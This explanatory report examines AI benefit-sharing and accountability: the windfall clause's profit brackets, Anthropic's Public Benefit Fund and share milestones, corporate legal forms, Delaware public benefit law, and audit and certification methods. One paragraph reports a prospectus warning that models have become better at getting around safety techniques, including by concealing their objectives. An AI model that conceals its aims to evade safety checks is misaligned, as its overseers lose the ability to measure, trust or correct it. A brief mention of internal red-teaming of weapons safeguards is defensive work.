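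Wider access multiplies a tool's effects, good or bad. If the University of Maryland had given its study assistant to all 40,000 students without testing it, many of them might have got lower grades. The most capable models could also be misused. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore combines sharing economic gains and transferring technology and skills with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Under such a scheme, a country might get a subsidised health service built on a powerful model without getting the model itself. This would be safer for others but would leave that country dependent on a foreign supplier.

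### The windfall clause

Developers can also share their profits from AI. One reason is need, since AI could make a few companies very rich while other people lose their jobs. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that these profits depend on the many people whose writing and drawings the models learned from.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise early on to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount would depend on the size of a company's profits relative to world economic output. As with income tax brackets, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket.

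| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

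A company with more ordinary success would owe very little. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $150 billion in profits would owe 1% of the last $30 billion, or $300 million. It would reach the 20% rate only if its annual profits exceeded $1.2 trillion.

The promise has a low expected cost because the windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion and would then owe the same amount every year. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Their stated assumptions appear to give a figure closer to $1 billion, but either amount is small for a company that might one day earn trillions.

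Critics ask why companies should choose how to spend such sums when governments could tax them and answer to voters. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a company only has to sign the Windfall Clause, whereas a tax needs a political majority. They add that the clause's money could go to people in any country, while an American tax would mostly benefit Americans, even if AI put people in Manila out of work.

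The harder problem is getting companies to keep the promise. A company about to make enormous profits would have strong reasons to move them to a subsidiary that never signed, or to look for a flaw in the contract. Investors might also prefer a rival that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues think that careful drafting can address some of these problems, but that it can't stop a company determined to break its word.

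### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has chosen to share ownership instead of promising future profits. On 18 October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, it announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic suggests the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

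The effect of the extra 2% depends on how one measures the 50%. If each step is 50% of the company's original value, a company that triples in value has risen by four steps, and the fund would have 5 + (4 × 2) = 13%. If each step is a 50% rise over the previous milestone, the rises compound. The second step comes at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the original value and the third at 3.375 times, so a company that tripled in value would have passed only two steps, and the fund would have 5 + (2 × 2) = 9%.

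The announcement doesn't make clear whether the required rises in share price compound, but Anthropic's later filing with the US securities regulator shows that they do. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the filing, the board may add up to 2% each time the share price rises 50% "above the prior share price milestone", starting from the price at which the company first sold shares to the public. That price was $83, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed in November.

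| Share price | Fund's largest stake if steps don't compound | Fund's largest stake under the actual terms |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 7% | 7% |
| $166.00 | 9% | 7% |
| $186.75 | 9% | 9% |
| $249.00 (three times $83) | 13% | 9% |
| $280.13 | 13% | 11% |

Even 9% is a maximum. The board can decide to add nothing, which would leave the fund at about 5%. A brief jump in the share price doesn't count, because shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. The company would also issue new shares for each addition, which slightly dilutes everyone's stake, including the fund's, so a fund that started with exactly 5% would end up with about 8.7% after two full additions.

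The initial gift was still worth about $70 billion, based on Token Runner's figure of 846,840,960 shares and a price of $83 each. That is around $200 for every American, or less than $9 for everyone on Earth, so the fund could do much more for a chosen group than for humanity as a whole. Anthropic's ideas for helping displaced workers rely heavily on public policy. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises them as wage insurance and capital accounts now, broader unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels, and regular payments similar to a basic income only if it rises far beyond that.

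Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Only the 5% is new; the rest comes from its co-founders' earlier pledges to give away 80% of their holdings and an older scheme that matches employees' donations.

How much good the fund does will depend on who runs it and how they choose projects. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and its board decides where the money goes until it approves another arrangement. This makes the fund flexible but gives no say to the people it is meant to help. The pledge came as the company prepared for a record share sale and the public grew more hostile to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies interested in public ownership may be looking for insurance against regulation. Mixed motives wouldn't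 make $70 billion less useful to the people who get it, but they would be a reason to judge the fund by what it pays for.

Some politicians want the public to own far more. Under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders put forward in June 2026, the largest AI companies would have to hand over half their stock, once, as a tax, and a national fund would hold the shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends to the public and support needs such as housing. President Trump has explored a voluntary version in which the government takes stakes in AI companies.

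| | Windfall clause | Anthropic's fund | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Part of very large profits | 5% of shares, perhaps more | 50% of shares |
| When | Only after a windfall | Now, with possible additions | Once, if the bill passes |
| Who can refuse | Any company that doesn't sign | The board can refuse further additions | No company the bill covers |
| Who could benefit | People anywhere | Whomever the board chooses | Mainly Americans |

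Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* warns that the Sanders and Trump plans could increase inequality between countries and distort the government's incentives. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it passed a rule that lowered the company's share price. Anthropic's fund has a smaller version of the same problem, because it has more to give away when Anthropic grows, even if the growth comes from products that do harm. The terms allow the fund to reduce this conflict by selling its shares early and investing in other things, but it would then miss any later rise in the shares' value.

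## What holds a developer to its stated public purpose?

Anthropic's board can leave the Public Benefit Fund at its starting size, and nobody outside the company can force the board to increase it. AI companies' broader promises to serve humanity raise the same enforcement problem on a larger scale. Some companies have adopted unusual legal forms to make those promises more credible, and outside researchers have begun to develop ways to check them.

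### Similar missions, different legal forms

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares three leading AI companies. Their missions are almost interchangeable, but their legal forms are not.

| Company | Stated mission | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders |
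| OpenAI | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | The nonprofit |
| Anthropic | "Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation with a special trust | The trust chooses most of them, stockholders the rest |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must balance with profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors could earn, although the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that the size of the cap was not transparent. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation and releasing it from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed the change to attract investment.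 Critics, including three Nobel laureates, signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors.

OpenAI has also shortened its mission statement, dropping commitments to safety and to being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim takes this as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products. But OpenAI still discusses safety when it explains its mission, and the shorter statement doesn't show that the company tests its models less. Outsiders could at least follow the changes, because American nonprofits must file public documents with the tax authorities every year. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic, which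 isn't a nonprofit, doesn't have to do this. Its mission has also changed since its 2021 charter, which promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

Anthropic tries to separate control of the company from profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Outside investors therefore can't take control by buying shares, which protects the mission for as long as the founders believe in it. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them,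 so the trust might not stop them if they changed their minds.

Investors face less risk of severe losses if they can override the directors whose job is to protect a company's mission, according to a paper described in Governance Intelligence. But those directors may then be less able to pursue safety.

Formal control of the board can also matter less than it seems. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. No shareholder could vote the directors out, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the groups surrounding a private AI company may threaten its mission more than traditional shareholders do.

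### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Suppose the developer of System A were such a corporation and its charter named reducing poverty as its public benefit. The directors would have to consider the ten people who stood to lose 500 a year, but they could still decide to build the system. A court would accept their decision if they were well informed and had no personal interest in it, and if some person of sound judgement would approve it.

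The ten people could not sue under this law, because directors owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier to qualify. At the sale price of $83 a share, 2% of the company was worth about $28 billion, while $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. A pension fund or a well-funded campaign group could easily afford that, but it would still have to win under a standard that favours the directors.

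The public can also appeal to state attorneys general, who supervise charities and can intervene if OpenAI's nonprofit neglects its charitable purpose. Critics of OpenAI's 2024 plan wrote to them for this reason. Alphabet's directors do not answer to a charity and have no legal duty to balance profit with a named public benefit.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. This is close to an evaluation plan, but the board chooses its own objectives and standards, and it doesn't have to compare the results with what would have happened without the company. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

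### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic has published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promises a new one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei says the company has made significant progress but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." The report assesses this progress under five "pillars".

An outsider can test a claim of progress if it comes with a target, an outcome measure and a counterfactual. The headlines of all five pillars describe a state of the world, which is better than listing company activities. But they contain no numbers or dates, and some would be hard to test. The last two columns of the table below suggest what a testable version might use.

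| Pillar | Possible outcome measure | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" | Serious incidents per million hours of use | Earlier models doing the same work |
| "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law" | Share of leading developers that pass an outside safety audit | Countries without such a law |
| "AI strengthens democracy and global stability" | Share of eligible people who get a public service | Similar offices without AI |
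| "AI expands prosperity and human flourishing" | Income and life satisfaction | People who get access a year later, by lottery |
| "AI's benefits are shared by everyone" | Gains to the poorest fifth of a population | Gains to everyone else |

Anthropic could not take full credit for most of these results. Amodei acknowledges that the company controls some outcomes directly, while others depend on governments and other partners. A safety law might pass because of Anthropic's lobbying, another company's accident, or both.

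The third pillar also contains a contestable value judgement. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page describes it as democracies holding the lead in AI and using it to serve the public better and promote peace. People in other countries might not regard that lead as a benefit to humanity. The lead would also suit Anthropic, an American company with Chinese competitors.

One of the foreword's more specific examples is that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, compared with up to a full day before. This claim gives the time saved over the old method, but faster reports help patients only if somebody acts on them sooner.

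In Burkina Faso, an International Rescue Committee team had Claude turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care, but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is now investigating the gap, and finding the cause could save lives, though someone might have noticed the gap using a spreadsheet instead of Claude. Amodei also writes that Claude found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity security flaws in widely used software, which is an output because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it.

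The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees with no financial stake can be more candid than executives. But the trustees choose most of the directors who oversee the work, so they are not fully independent reviewers.

Anthropic has written more testable goals for its safety work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic says it met the goal in October 2026, but it judged its own success, and the goal doesn't measure how much misuse the method prevents. A benefit report could still use the same format. It might predict, for example, that by a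 certain date patients at clinics that use Claude will wait less for treatment than patients at similar clinics that don't.

Every two years, OpenAI must give its stockholders the same kind of statement as Anthropic. Alphabet doesn't have to, because it is an ordinary corporation. Neither OpenAI's mission nor Alphabet's would pass the test by itself. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, but it includes no way to tell whether that has happened. Manyika's criterion for Google, who AI helps, is closer to an outcome measure, but it would still need the number of people helped, the size of the effect and a comparison.

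### Does the legal form change what companies do?

In a report published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, law professor Lévesque is pessimistic about whether developers keep to their stated purpose. All three companies started from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. Yet Lévesque finds that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and put their financial interest first whenever it conflicts with that purpose.

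The main explanation is that companies need so much money to train and run their models that they have to keep investors happy. Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round in September 2025, and it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company, and then to a public benefit corporation, fits the same pattern.

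Anthropic's finances also offer some evidence against this explanation. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and that it took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can afford to turn down some profitable work. But Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it will need far more money.

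Anthropic's dispute with the US government is harder to reconcile with the claim that financial interest always overrides a developer's stated purpose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to give the government unrestricted permission to use its models for lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and drive customers away.

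The refusal may also have helped commercially, for instance with customers or staff who admired it. Nobody can tell whether the legal form made any difference, since the same founders might have refused while running an ordinary corporation. The three companies also differ in their products, leaders and investors, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of legal form. OpenAI's history supports Lévesque's more modest conclusion well, that corporate structure alone doesn't secure the mission. The claim that companies resolve every conflict in favour of money is much harder to prove.

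Lévesque (2026) predicts in *Coming Soon*, a summary published before the full report, that selling shares to the public will weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. Selling shares also makes shareholder activism possible and makes companies more accountable under securities law. At Anthropic, activists could propose resolutions and ask awkward questions, but the founders could outvote them.

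Securities law may be more powerful. Investors can sue a listed company over false or misleading statements about important facts. If a company said it had found 33,000 security flaws and the real number was 3,000, investors might have a case. They would have a much weaker one if it said that it benefits humanity, because American courts usually treat such vague optimism as sales talk. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their claims of benefit vague. They also have a reason to say little about their systems' weaknesses because, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, publishing these helps competitors and people who want to sue.

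The rules have the opposite effect on statements about risk. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if it happens. Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks, according to Nolan. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could concentrate power and wealth. It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

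These warnings are useful to anyone reading the Public Benefit Report because they concern the same goals as its first and fifth pillars. But they don't commit Anthropic to doing anything about the risks. Readers disagree about how frank the warnings are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company about to go public, while Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

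### The Impact-AI method

Internal impact assessments leave a company to examine itself. The audit by Züger and colleagues, called the Impact-AI method, brings in outsiders. The auditors first study the project's documents and talk to independent experts in its field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the person who leads the organisation's side of the project and two with the technical lead:

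1. On governance, they ask about the project's goal, its theory of change, who makes decisions, and why it uses AI instead of something simpler.
2. On the project's wider effects, they ask about access for disabled users, complaints, working conditions, possible harms and funding.
3. On the model and data, they ask how the system works, how well it performs and where its data came from.
4. On the system's sustainability, they ask about discrimination, privacy, energy, materials and whether others can reuse the model.

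The interviews contain 218 questions in total. The auditors also speak to users and affected people if they think the project requires it. They analyse the transcripts and documents, then rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-point colour scale from green to red. The method doesn't award a label, so a reader can see, for example, that a project does well on privacy but badly on energy use, and decide which matters more.

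Only one of the 32 criteria is whether there is convincing evidence that the project achieved its intended outcomes. Many of the others are about whether its team has considered, explained or documented something. The company behind the crop-advice chatbot could get green ratings for most of them even if harvests never improved. Some questions also reflect the auditors' own views. One question for project leaders is whether AI systems "inherently built on practices of extraction" could ever be in the public interest. Someone who thinks that most AI is not exploitative would find this hard to answer.

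Züger and colleagues spent about eight months developing the method with two campaign groups, Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good. They tested it on a project at their own institute, HIIG in Berlin, and had used it for two audits by January 2026. They plan to audit 15 projects, and to describe the best and worst cases for each criterion so that different auditors give similar ratings. HIIG's *Impact AI* page now lists 25 criteria and three case studies on AI and democracy. The first covers Full Fact AI, software that helps journalists find claims worth checking.

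Projects volunteer for these audits, so those with the weakest evidence can choose not to take part. In an interview with Döbereiner in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger doubted that leading AI companies would be interested, because they seem to be giving sustainability and the public interest less priority.

### Assurance and certification

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to get involved earlier. They borrow the word "assurance" from accounting, where an audit checks whether a company's figures are accurate, while assurance also examines how the company produced them. For an AI system, assurance can begin during design and is meant to help the developer improve. The assessors interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, compare the work with a table of best practices,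 and write a report with recommendations.

The team tried this on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The results suggest the process is usable and can find problems specific to each system. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they say it needs larger and longer studies. They don't claim to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

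Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose going further, with independent certificates for systems that meet basic standards of governance and have evidence of positive outcomes. A developer might want a certificate because it could make a good system profitable to build. Suppose schools would pay $10 per pupil for a tutor that works and $2 for one that doesn't, and half of all tutors work. If schools can't tell which is which, they will offer about $6. A company that spends $7 per pupil to build a good tutor would lose money at that price. With a certificate that schools trust, it could charge $10 and make a profit as long as the certificate cost less than $3 per pupil.

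| Method | When it happens | What comes out | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact-AI | After a system is in use | Ratings on separate criteria | A few projects that agreed to take part |
| Third-party assurance | Throughout a system's life | A report with recommendations | Two systems and six expert interviews |
| Certification of benefit | Before a buyer chooses, with later checks | A mark that buyers can recognise | A proposal that draws on certificates in other industries |

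A certificate is the easiest of these for a buyer to use, but a bad one could do the most damage. Certifiers who mostly examined a developer's procedures might have approved the University of Maryland's study assistant, which lowered students' grades. Certifiers would also need to state what they had compared the system with, and renew the certificate when the model changed. If developers paid them, they would have a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the sellers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The Digital Trust Council, which published the proposal, also has an interest in certification.

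### Advertising, or something to hold companies to?

Critics see many claims of public benefit as advertising. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of public benefit status "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". On this view, a noble mission reassures customers and regulators while the company gives up little.

Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) presents an analysis of 154 statements that AI will benefit the climate overall, made by companies such as Google and Microsoft and by bodies such as the International Energy Agency. Only 26% of the statements cited published academic papers, and 36% cited no evidence. The analysis also found that many statements did not clearly distinguish chatbots from older kinds of AI that use much less energy, such as wind-forecasting software, and it found no case in which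 a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

The campaigners who commissioned the analysis describe the other 74% of claims as "unproven". But 38% of the claims cited other evidence, and a company's own data can be sound without appearing in a journal. The analysis examined what the claims cited and did not measure AI's effect on emissions. It therefore shows that the companies and institutions argued badly, but not that AI does more harm than good to the climate.

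Companies also rarely publish the work behind their assurances. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their social impact, found that just 24 of the technology companies it assessed explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI affects human rights.

The opposing argument is that a public promise gives people something to use against the company that made it. OpenAI's critics could appeal to the attorneys general because OpenAI had declared a charitable purpose, and the nonprofit kept control. The critics would have had no such case if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company. Anthropic's annual reports will also let readers compare each year's claims with the previous year's and see whether the company has dropped an embarrassing measure.

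Both arguments are right, but about different promises. OpenAI's charitable purpose constrained the company because officials could act on it, though the company still gave up its old legal form. Any developer can promise on a web page to "benefit humanity", because almost nothing it does would clearly break that promise. The housing office's software supplier would take a real risk if it publicly promised the results it forecast and let an outsider publish the actual ones.

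Delaware law lets an AI company that is a public benefit corporation promise in its charter or bylaws to publish its benefit report and have an outsider check it against an independent standard. The directors would need a stockholder vote to remove the promise from the charter, but at Anthropic the founders could probably win that vote by themselves.
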